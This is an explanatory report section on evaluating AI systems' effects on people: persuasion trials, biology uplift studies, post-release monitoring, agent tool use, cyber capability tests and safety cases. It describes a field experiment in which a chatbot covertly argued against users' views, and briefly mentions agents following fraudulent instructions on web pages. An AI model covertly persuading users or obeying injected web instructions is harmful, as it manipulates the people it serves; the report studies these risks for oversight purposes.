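### Paid participants and ordinary users

The main objection to these trials is that researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot about a subject they might never raise themselves. AISI acknowledges that it is unclear how often people would have such long, detailed political discussions by choice. It also says there is little evidence so far of anyone using AI for malicious persuasion on a large scale.

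*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested the objection directly in a recent field experiment. Researchers built their own chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different versions for eight weeks. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the topic came up naturally. At the end, some participants who had used an unmodified version had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

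The single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034, about a tenth as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, the conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1 percentage point, though the second shift could easily be zero.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Although the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more chances, it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden persuasion group never encountered the topic.

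But the rarity of persuasive messages explains only part of the gap. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the hidden version raised the share who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. If those additional people had changed their views as much as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times the measured effect. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a discussion of the issue.

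Timing probably also explains some of the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people in the other group had seen their last argument days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. This is only suggestive, because people who had recently discussed money or work may have differed from the rest.

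The field experiment doesn't fully resolve the objection. Its participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. The chatbot was also deliberately subtle. A more aggressive company might have had more effect, but it would have risked its customers noticing. Even with the subtle version, participants were more likely to say the chatbot seemed biased and less willing to keep using it.

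The *Science* study estimates the effect a persuasive conversation can have once it happens, which is useful if a campaign plans to start such conversations itself. The field experiment comes closer to showing what would happen if a company secretly changed the instructions of a general-purpose chatbot. Multiplying the effect in the *Science* study by the number of chatbot users would greatly exaggerate the danger of such a change.

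People rarely choose to debate basic income with a chatbot, but some talk to one for hours for companionship because they are lonely. Kirk and colleagues had a cross-section of adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes a day, so their average could instead understate the effect on the heaviest users. Researchers can't ethically test this by assigning vulnerable people to hours of daily use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that ethical concerns make it hard to study manipulation in realistic settings.

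Evaluators can get closer to ordinary use by randomising who is offered a chatbot and letting people decide whether to use it. The benefits agency could show its chatbot to a random half of its website's visitors, then compare the two halves, including the people who ignored the chatbot. This would measure the effect of making the chatbot available, which is what the agency is deciding whether to do. The agency wouldn't have to pay anyone to take part, but it would need a very large trial to detect the effect if only a tenth of visitors used the chatbot.

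## Uplift studies: measuring how much AI helps people do a task

The persuasion trials measured how AI changes what people believe and do. Uplift studies use similar experiments to measure how much AI helps people do something they are already trying to do. The basic calculation is a subtraction:

*uplift = performance with AI − performance with the best alternative*

Suppose 20% of novices can complete a laboratory procedure with AI's help, and 15% can complete it using ordinary internet search. The uplift is 5 percentage points. If the evaluators instead gave the second group only a textbook, and 5% succeeded, the difference would be 15 points, but 10 of those points would come from internet access.

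Some researchers report uplift as a ratio of success rates instead of a difference, which can give a different impression of its size. Increases from 1% to 4% and from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but the first is a gain of 3 percentage points and the second a gain of 60.

A model's own test scores can't show how much it would help an attacker. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a virology troubleshooting test in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. A novice with the same model might still fail, because novices may not know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer or have the manual skill to follow a right one. Test scores can also understate the danger, because exam questions don't measure the help a model could give by coaching someone for weeks, explaining unfamiliar terms and suggesting what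 to try after each failure.

### Two studies of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone had the internet, and half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without.

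Zhang and colleagues tested novices with models from about the same period and got a very different result. On biology questions and computer-based problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
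|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 10 novices without a science or engineering background and 47 with one |
| Assignment | Random | Alternating between conditions for the 10, random for the 47 |
| Comparison | Internet with AI blocked | Internet without AI |
| Task | Five physical laboratory tasks | Eight sets of questions and computer-based problems |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
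| Main result | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. A novice answering a written question can copy the model's answer without understanding it, so the study measures something close to the model's own ability. The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the procedure by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show techniques that are hard to describe.

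The laboratory trial did find signs that AI helped. In a cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a further analysis, chosen after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

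The participants' own opinions would have been a poor guide to how much AI helped. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Choices in designing a study

American guidance on uplift studies is still a draft. NIST's centre for AI testing released the first public version, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

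For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. Their difficulties began with recruitment. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers for a study of misuse, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and persistence may be quite different. CREST describes research that recommends also studying malicious actors' preferences and their readiness to adopt new technology.

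Even a good sample of ordinary people may not include the rare person who could use AI to cause harm. Suppose only 1 novice in 100 has the talent and patience to do so. A trial that gives AI to 77 novices would then have a 46% chance of including no such person.

The control condition is also difficult, because AI is now part of ordinary tools. Hong and colleagues had to block even the AI summaries in search engines, so their trial compares AI with a kind of internet that fewer people now use. An institute advising on a new model may also want to compare it with models that are already public. If 10% of novices succeed with the internet, 18% with an existing public model and 20% with the new one, the new model gives 10 percentage points of uplift over the internet but only 2 over the existing model.

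Comparing each model only with the last one can hide a large cumulative increase. Five releases could each add 2 percentage points without any of them looking alarming, even though together they would double the original success rate. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Reporting both comparisons would avoid it.

People in the control group may also use AI secretly. If AI doubles success from 10% to 20%, but a fifth of the control group uses it anyway, the control group's success rate will be 12% and the measured uplift will be 8 points instead of 10. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Other researchers have offered an amnesty at the end, so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay. Paying people for success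 makes a study more realistic, but it gives the control group a reason to cheat.

The task has to be narrow enough to study but close enough to the real activity for the result to matter. One interviewee who was planning a cybersecurity study said, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so their participants didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. A study that finds no uplift on one route to a harm leaves the other routes untested.

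How much training participants should get depends on what the institute wants to know. Someone who has never used a chatbot may gain little from it today and much more after six months of practice. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of general training before assigning them to groups, which is reasonable for studying fairly new users but doesn't show what an experienced user could do. Practice alone may not make people more successful, though, since participants who used the models more heavily were not detectably more likely to succeed at growing cells.

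A short study may end before anyone can finish the task. Running it for longer gives participants more opportunities to swap advice and the developer more time to change the model. Zhang and colleagues asked participants at regular intervals for their best guess, which shows evaluators when AI stops helping. They couldn't see this from a single answer at the end.

Evaluators can record whether participants finish the task or how far they get. Finishing is easier to interpret, but if hardly anyone finishes, evaluators learn little about the rest. Recording each step provides more information, though someone who completes nine steps out of ten may still be no threat. The people judging the work should not know which participants had access to AI. In the laboratory trial, staff mixed samples from both groups before assessing them. Participants always know whether they are using AI, so their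 expectations may affect how hard they try.

Finally, evaluators should choose the main outcome and the analysis in advance. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, and their analysis plan before they learned which group each person was in. They counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as having failed, unless they had already succeeded at a task under the trial's rules. Among those who stayed, AI's advantage at growing cells was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of everyone, because AI might influence who stays. The researchers also tested several tasks, which makes a chance finding more likely.

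### How many people a study needs

Suppose evaluators want to detect a rise in success from 10% to 20%. They decide to accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and they want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 197*

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.09 and 0.16 are the chance variation in each group (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.2 × 0.8), and the 0.10 is the difference the study is meant to detect. The study therefore needs about 394 people in total. The median size of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees was 110 people.

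With 40 people per group, the chance of detecting the same rise falls to about 24%. If four people succeed without AI and six succeed with it, the measured uplift is 5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points worse to 19 points better. This result is compatible with AI nearly tripling the success rate, so it would be a mistake to report that AI made no difference.

A small study can still rule out a very large effect. If AI raised success from 10% to 50%, a study with 40 people per group would almost certainly detect it.

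An institute that wants to use a null result as reassurance should first decide how much uplift would worry it. If its limit is 5 percentage points, the whole confidence interval has to lie below 5. Even if exactly 10% of people succeeded in both groups, the study would need about 277 people per group.

A study can easily end up too small, as the laboratory trial did when its tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which called for about 75 people per group. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, roughly a rise from 6.6% to 12%. The confidence interval for the main outcome runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial is therefore good evidence against the large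 effect the researchers planned for, but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

Studies of rarer outcomes need more participants. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 430 people per group, more than twice as many as a rise from 10% to 20%. An institute could run a larger pilot to better estimate the base rate, give participants more time, or use progress through the steps as its main outcome.

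### How the results age

Wani (2026), in *AI RCTs Are Booming*, points out that it is hard to randomise access to a technology that is changing quickly while more people adopt it. During the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the researchers gave the AI group access to both. Their report came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. It therefore describes the effect of a changing set of models, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

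Some changes to a model are harder to see. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had started refusing more requests. If participants join a study at different times, some may then use a more helpful version than others. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version. But the results would still go out of date, and keeping one version in use for months may make the study less like ordinary use.

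Users also change. The gap between the models' own scores and those of novices using them suggests that people could gain more from the same model by learning to use it better. Paskov and colleagues report a concern that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they might use it a few years after a model's release. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the second question is more important, because the developer can't withdraw the model.

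This makes old null results less useful than old positive ones. If a 2025 model clearly helped novices do something dangerous, a stronger successor probably would too, unless its safeguards were better. If the 2025 model didn't help, its successor still might.

### Estimating uplift without a new trial

Institutes can't run an eight-week trial for every release, so they need quicker ways to estimate uplift, such as simpler proxy tasks shared by several organisations. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested building libraries of these tasks, which would spread the cost and make studies easier to compare. As with the spoilers in NIST's pilot, someone would still have to show that success on the proxy predicts success on the real task. Shared tasks can also leak onto the internet. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early on one set of questions because participants had found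 some of them online.

Forecasts require even fewer resources. Before the laboratory results were known, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 percentage points. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the trial detected no gain. This is a good reason not to use forecasts in place of measurement, though one trial can't show that they are always too high. Forecasts may be more useful for planning trials. With the forecast rates, the formula above gives about 106 people per group, which is more than the trial had.

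AI agents could stand in for people in a pilot. They can quickly reveal confusing instructions or an unintended shortcut in a task, but their success rate is poor evidence of how often novices would succeed, especially when the task involves physical work.

For legitimate uses, an organisation can measure uplift by launching a tool gradually. The welfare agency could introduce an assistant for its caseworkers one office at a time, in random order, and compare offices that have it with offices still waiting. This would show how the assistant affects real staff doing their usual work. Evaluators can't study misuse this way, because they would have to give a dangerous tool to real criminals.

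Automated tests are probably the best way to keep up with new models, provided that evaluators use trials to interpret the scores. Evaluators could run the same automated test on every model used in a trial and work out how the scores relate to the measured uplift. For example, if models that scored 40%, 60% and 80% gave uplifts of 2, 5 and 8 points, and the pattern continued, a new model that scored 90% would give an uplift of 9.5 points. The evaluators could estimate this without recruiting participants for a new trial.

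Real data would be much less tidy. Even with 197 people per group, each of those uplifts would have a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so the apparent pattern could be chance. The pattern also might not hold for the new model, because its score lies outside the range that the trials covered. In a ten-step procedure with one attempt at each step, a novice who gets each step right 80% of the time will finish 11% of the time, but one who gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 60% of the time. A modest improvement in the model's advice could therefore cause a sudden jump in how many people finish. Measuring uplift at each step would give evaluators a better chance of predicting such a jump.

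The calibration would also apply only to similar tasks. Mid-2025 models did well on biology tests and greatly improved novices' answers to computer-based problems, but had no detectable effect on the main outcome in the laboratory. An institute that calibrated its automated test on the computer-based problems would have predicted far too much uplift in the laboratory. It would need a separate calibration for physical work, and an occasional new trial to check whether automated scores still predicted uplift. Before each trial, it could publish its prediction from the automated scores so that outsiders could compare it with the result.

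## After release: observing use, effects and incidents

Trials and tests can estimate how an AI system affects its users, but not how many people will use it or what for. The welfare agency can only forecast 200,000 consultations a year before launch, but afterwards it can count them. It may also discover that many people use the benefits chatbot to draft letters to their landlords, which nobody tested. It can also see gradual changes, such as staff spending less time on each claim as they come to trust the chatbot.

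Evaluators can draw on several kinds of evidence about a released system, each with its own bias.

| Source | What it can show | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Population survey | How many people use AI for a purpose, and how many don't | People forget or hide their use, or don't know they are using AI |
| Usage logs | What people ask and what the system replies | Logs cover one company's customers and end when the conversation does |
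| Deployer's records | What users did next and what happened to them | Records miss people who never came back, and staff who use AI privately |
| Incident reports | That a harm can happen, and how | Dramatic harms get reported, and nobody counts the uses that went well |
| Comparison of users with non-users | Whether users fare worse | People who choose to use AI may have been different to begin with |

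### How many people use AI for emotional support

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, selected to match the census. Of these, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Given the sample size, the true daily figure could plausibly be between about 3% and 5%.

These figures measure exposure and don't show whether chatbots harmed or helped anyone. The 4% could include someone who has stopped seeing friends, someone who chats for five minutes on the bus, and someone whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor. Exposure figures are still useful because they help estimate how many people a given risk would affect. In a country of 50 million adults, 4% is 2 million people. If daily use seriously harmed one user in 1,000, it would harm 2,000 people, but the survey didn't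 measure the rate of harm, which could be zero.

The survey and AISI's month-long trial of attachment had the same number of participants, so the two groups may be the same people. If so, the survey left out anyone unwilling to talk to an AI every weekday, and its figures may be too high. Matching the sample to the census by age or region wouldn't correct this.

A separate British survey by the Oxford Internet Institute found that 67% of respondents trusted language models for health information. Its lead author, Florence Enock, says much more research is needed on the wider effects of using AI for emotional support, including when it risks replacing important human relationships.

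AISI also looked for signs of dependence in a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with AI characters. During one outage, posting rose from its average of about 33 posts an hour to more than 30 times that rate, and many people described anxiety, restlessness or disrupted sleep. The outage began for reasons unrelated to users' moods, so it very probably caused the surge. The posts are evidence that some users are dependent on the service, but they don't show how many, because people also complain when a game or a bank's website stops working, and those who post are likely to be the most upset.

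### Voters who asked chatbots about politics

AISI combined a survey with an experiment to study how many people ask chatbots about politics and how doing so affects them, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The survey covered 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the UK general election of July 2024. It found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs.

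The study's summary describes this as people seeking information relevant to their vote in the week before the election. But the questionnaire covered the previous four weeks and any "UK current affairs or political issues", so someone who had asked about a rail strike three weeks earlier would count. On a different question, about which sources they had used to find out about politics, only 9% of people chose chatbots, while 54% chose television. The share who used a chatbot to help decide their vote could therefore be well below 13%.

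Surveys can also miss people who don't realise they are using AI. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that only a small share of American voters "knowingly" turn to chatbots for political information. But language models are a primary tool for fact-checking and moderating posts on social media, so they influence what many other voters read.

Of the British voters who had used chatbots for politics, 87% considered them accurate. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because people usually ask about things they don't already know. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 1,147 other people. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

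Whether people did their research with a chatbot or with search, their belief in the true statements rose and their belief in the false ones fell by about the same amount. Those with a chatbot took 18 minutes on average, and those using search took 20. In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to agree with the user or to argue for a randomly chosen side, and found no difference in what people learned. Similar instructions had large effects in the persuasion trials, but those trials measured opinions about policies, which can change even when someone's factual beliefs do not.

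The title's "as effectively" is a little too strong. In the researchers' statistical model, research had an average effect of 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range of −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of up to 0.05 either way would be negligible. Showing equivalence would require the whole range to fall within those limits, but it extends beyond both, so chatbots could have taught people noticeably less or more than search did. The experiment is still good evidence that chatbots don't leave people worse informed than before.

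AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* (2025) concludes that worries about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated", but acknowledges that the results come from one country, one election and short sessions. The study also compared chatbots from 2024 with a search engine without AI, whereas most search engines now add AI summaries.

Evaluators can combine the two halves of the study only if voters use chatbots roughly as the participants did. They can partly check this with usage logs. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 248,935 political messages sent to AI systems. About 65% sought information or an explanation, 13% involved writing or drafting, and 12% involved processing documents. The experiment therefore covered the most common use, but more than a third of the messages had purposes it didn't test.

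### Logs, records and reports

Logs record what people really ask, but counting messages can overrepresent heavy users. If one person sends 500 messages a week and 500 other people send one each, that one person accounts for half of all messages. To find out how many people are at risk, an evaluator has to count users, which requires the company to link messages to accounts and increases the privacy risk.

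The American centre held three workshops in 2025 to collect practitioners' views of such problems, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that logs often don't show what users intended, and that findings from one company's system may not apply to another's. Companies may also need users' consent to share logs legally, or may have promised business customers not to share them.

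The welfare agency could link the chatbot's answers to its records of claims it later had to correct. But those records would miss people the chatbot had discouraged from claiming, as well as staff who use AI through personal accounts, a problem workshop participants raised. User feedback has a different bias. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

Incident reports are most useful for discovering harms that nobody predicted. They are poor measures of how common those harms are, because each database has its own criteria, companies have little incentive to report, and coverage depends heavily on the news. The number of reports can rise while the risk falls. Suppose journalists report 50 incidents in a year with 1 million conversations, and 80 in a year with 4 million. The number of reported incidents has risen by 60%, but the rate has fallen from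 50 to 20 per million conversations.

Small harms to many people may go unreported. If a chatbot's mistakes cost each of 3,000 claimants £20, many won't notice and few will complain, although together they lose £60,000. Checking a random sample of paid claims would find this loss.

Rao and colleagues include large-scale impacts among their six categories of monitoring, but their report covers only measurements of an AI system and the components that interact with it directly. It leaves out social indicators and economic trends, so an organisation that wants to know whether chatbots are increasing demand on emergency services, for example, would need other guidance.

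### What agents can do

AI agents create a further problem, because survey respondents may not know what an agent did on their behalf. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied agent use through the tools that people build for agents. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A program called an MCP server might let an agent read a calendar, control a web browser or send cryptocurrency.

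Stein, who works at AISI and Oxford, searched the software site GitHub and the registry Smithery. A language model helped narrow 73,338 possible servers to 19,388 genuine ones, which offered 177,436 tools. The model then sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read information, analyse it or take action. Human checkers agreed with 81% of its labels.

Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Most tools for taking action supported occupations where mistakes have moderate consequences, but finance had more high-stakes tools than expected from the overall pattern.

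Downloads are only a rough measure of use because they count installations. A developer who installs the same server on ten machines adds ten downloads, while an agent that uses one installed tool a thousand times adds one. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. The study also excludes private tools and many ready-made connections in products such as ChatGPT, which ordinary users are more likely to use. Stein warns that the data may mainly show what developers are trying out.

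Counting the tools available to AI agents is better suited to early warning than to measuring current use. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, before Anthropic added its own in April 2025 and OpenAI in August. The work on payments was part of a trial with British financial authorities, and AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* describes the project as a collaboration with the Bank of England. A regulator that sees payment tools spreading can start asking banks and developers how people use them, though the number of tools doesn't show whether anyone has lost money.

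The method may soon become less informative. Agents increasingly use general-purpose tools such as web browsers, and download counts don't show whether an agent used a browser to buy a train ticket or move someone's savings. AI helped write 62% of the new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. If agents start building their own tools as needed, there may be no public tools to count.

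### Technical tests of released models

The American centre also assesses models after release, but these assessments mostly measure what the models can do. In 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI concluded in its April 2026 evaluation that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

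In July 2026, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and no users took part in the evaluation.

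Testing released models this way is useful because an institute may have no earlier access to a foreign developer's model, and because it can publish benchmark results while organisations are still deciding whether to adopt the model. The Kimi K3 results appeared before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. Publication can still be slow. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that the centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results "languish[ed] internally for months" while the Commerce Department's leaders failed to decide what to do.

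Some of these evaluations come close to questions about people. CAISI found that another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. It also counted downloads from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 at the same stage. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the centre counted 97.5 million queries to DeepSeek V3.1 in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

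One company can download a model once and serve a million people with it, and one program can send a million queries. Download and query counts therefore don't show how many Chinese speakers read the model's political answers, or whether those answers changed their minds. The centre could find out with a survey and a trial, as AISI did with British voters.

### Did the AI cause the harm?

Harm often rises at the same time as AI use, and it is hard to tell whether one caused the other. Suppose the welfare agency launches its chatbot in its northern offices but not its southern ones. In the same year, the government makes the benefit rules more complicated.

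| | Claims with mistakes, year before | Claims with mistakes, year after |
|---|---|---|
| Northern offices (with the chatbot) | 20% | 26% |
| Southern offices (without it) | 20% | 24% |

Mistakes rose by 6 percentage points in the north, which had the chatbot, and by 4 points in the south, probably because of the new rules. If the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the chatbot accounts for only 2 points of the north's rise. Someone who looked only at the north would attribute all 6 points to the chatbot.

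Comparing users with non-users would also mislead. Suppose 40% of northern claimants used the chatbot, and 32% of their claims contained mistakes, compared with 22% of other northerners' claims. If the chatbot affected only its users, its 2-point effect across the whole region means it raised the share of users' claims with mistakes by 5 points (2 ÷ 0.4). The other 5 points of the 10-point gap arose because people with complicated claims, who would have made more mistakes anyway, were more likely to ask the chatbot for help.

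The agency can make the regional comparison because it controls where the chatbot is available and has the results of every claim. It should check that mistakes in the two regions followed similar trends in earlier years, and that southerners weren't using a public chatbot instead.

Public chatbots are harder to study, because they usually become available to a whole country at once. If daily users of AI companions are lonelier than other people, the companions may be making them lonely, or lonely people may be seeking them out. To separate these explanations, evaluators would need to know how lonely people were before they started using companions, and follow them over time. Ideally, use would also vary for a reason unrelated to loneliness, such as a feature reaching some users months before others.

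Developers hold much of the information about how AI products are used, including who uses them, how heavily, and when each person received a new version. They can also give different versions to randomly chosen users. Information about outcomes is in medical records, benefit files and people's own accounts of their lives. To study effects, someone would have to link both kinds of data for the same individuals, with their consent and strong privacy protection.

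None of the institute studies described here did this. Even the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers, would need outcome data from hospitals or national agencies.

An institute could make some progress without developers' help by surveying the same people every six months, starting before many of them use AI companions. The survey would have to be large, because if 4% of people are daily users, finding 1,000 of them takes a sample of 25,000. At that rate, AISI's survey would have included only about 80 daily users. The institute could also ask respondents to download and share their chat histories, although people with more to hide might be less likely to agree.

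### Using the findings in the next test

Rao and colleagues say that one purpose of monitoring is to feed findings from real use back into pre-release testing. If the benefits chatbot's logs showed that people often forgot to mention their savings, the agency could add questions that leave out savings to its automated test and fail any chatbot that didn't ask about them. The agency should also record how far the old test's error rate was from the error rate in real use, which would help it interpret the next test result.

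The institutes could use their own findings in the same way. The number of people who use AI for emotional support every day strengthens the case for testing repeated sessions before release. The growth of payment tools is a reason to test whether agents send money to the wrong person or follow a fraudulent instruction on a web page.

None of the institutes' publications discussed here describes an institute changing a pre-release test because of harm it had observed in ordinary use. The closest example is the audit-based test questions in the Los Angeles caseworker study. Those questions came from errors in real benefit cases rather than a chatbot's mistakes, but the method would work just as well with a chatbot's logs. Evaluators would need to keep drawing new questions from recent use so that developers don't just tune their chatbots to the old ones.

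### A proposal for studying longer-term effects

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that this work needs a new evaluation system because existing methods and expertise are scattered. They distinguish an AI system's first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate, from its second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using it. For example, a wrong answer about savings is a first-order effect. If claimants stop calling the agency's advisers and the agency closes its phone line, that is a second-order effect.

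The proposed testing hubs would bring together experts from universities, industry and civil society. Organisations would take their questions to a hub, and members of the public would take part in the tests and help define what to measure. The hubs would combine red teaming with field tests, in which hundreds or thousands of people would use a system in several sessions over days or weeks so that evaluators could see how users' behaviour changed.

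Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that others see such work as slow and expensive compared with benchmarks. It needs people with different skills, facilities that can host both the technology and its users, and procedures for protecting participants. They don't estimate the cost. As a rough guide, paying 1,000 people £12 an hour for ten hours to take part in one study of one system would cost £120,000, before any spending on staff, software or annotators. That is more than half of the largest grant in AISI's systemic safety scheme.

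Shared hubs could reduce the cost, since ten welfare agencies could use the same software, recruitment panel and ethics procedures. They could also make it easier to repeat a study when a new model comes out. But the organisations that propose studies may also fund them, and an agency that has already bought a chatbot may not ask whether it should have. An institute or a claimants' charity would need some public money to have a hub study that question.

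The hubs would be better at studying changes in people than changes in society. A field test of several weeks could show that claimants had stopped checking the chatbot's answers, but it would end long before the agency closed its phone line. Schwartz and colleagues themselves warn that feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically reveal effects on democracy or the economy. To study those, a hub would also need several years of records from agencies and companies, including some that adopted AI late or not at all.

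## Reporting findings and getting them acted on

When the welfare agency decides whether to launch its benefits chatbot, it may have an automated test score, the results of a trial, the opinions of experienced caseworkers and a charity's letter about claimants who had trouble. It can't average these, because they measure different things. It first has to work out how each one bears on the decision.

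Suppose the trial offered the chatbot to 1,000 people and the usual phone line to another 1,000.

| | Phone line | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who submitted a claim | 800 | 740 |
| Claims with mistakes | 160 (20%) | 111 (15%) |

The chatbot seems to help, but the charity writes that the chatbot wrongly told several clients that they didn't qualify. Both can be true, because the trial counted mistakes only in submitted claims, and 60 fewer people in the chatbot group submitted one. If 40 of those 60 were entitled to the benefit, the chatbot led to 49 fewer claims with mistakes but cost 40 people the entire benefit.

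The agency couldn't tell from the charity's letter how common the problem was, but it learned where to look in the trial results. Caseworkers could then judge how many of the missing claimants probably qualified, and the automated test could show which rules the chatbot gets wrong. NIST gives a similar reason for running field tests alongside automated tests and red teaming: together they can show how often, and for whom, a system does good or harm.

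Experts are more reliable at judging cases like these than at predicting unmeasured effects. In the laboratory uplift trial, forecasters expected AI to more than double novices' success rate, but the trial detected no increase.

### An index, a profile or an argument

The agency could give its managers a single index, which would make it easy to track a chatbot from month to month but would not show how the evaluators weighed the results. As in NIST's pilot, averaging the results can hide a serious weakness, and reporting only the worst result leaves out the others.

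A profile gives a separate result for each layer. For the chatbot, it might show that 5% of test answers were wrong, that mistakes in claims fell but so did the number of people claiming, and that nobody had studied the effect on the agency's other services. A bad result stays visible, but a manager who wants to launch can quote only the good ones. A profile can also hide how much evidence supports each result, and readers may assume that an untested layer is safe.

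The third option is what engineers call a safety case, a written argument that ties each claim to its evidence. AISI defines it as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. AISI has published a template for arguing that a model can't carry out cyber-attacks, and an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. The welfare agency could use the same structure to argue that its chatbot won't increase the number of people who lose money they are entitled to.

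| Claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gets fewer than 8% of real conversations wrong | Experts found 20 errors in 400 conversations | All the conversations were in English |
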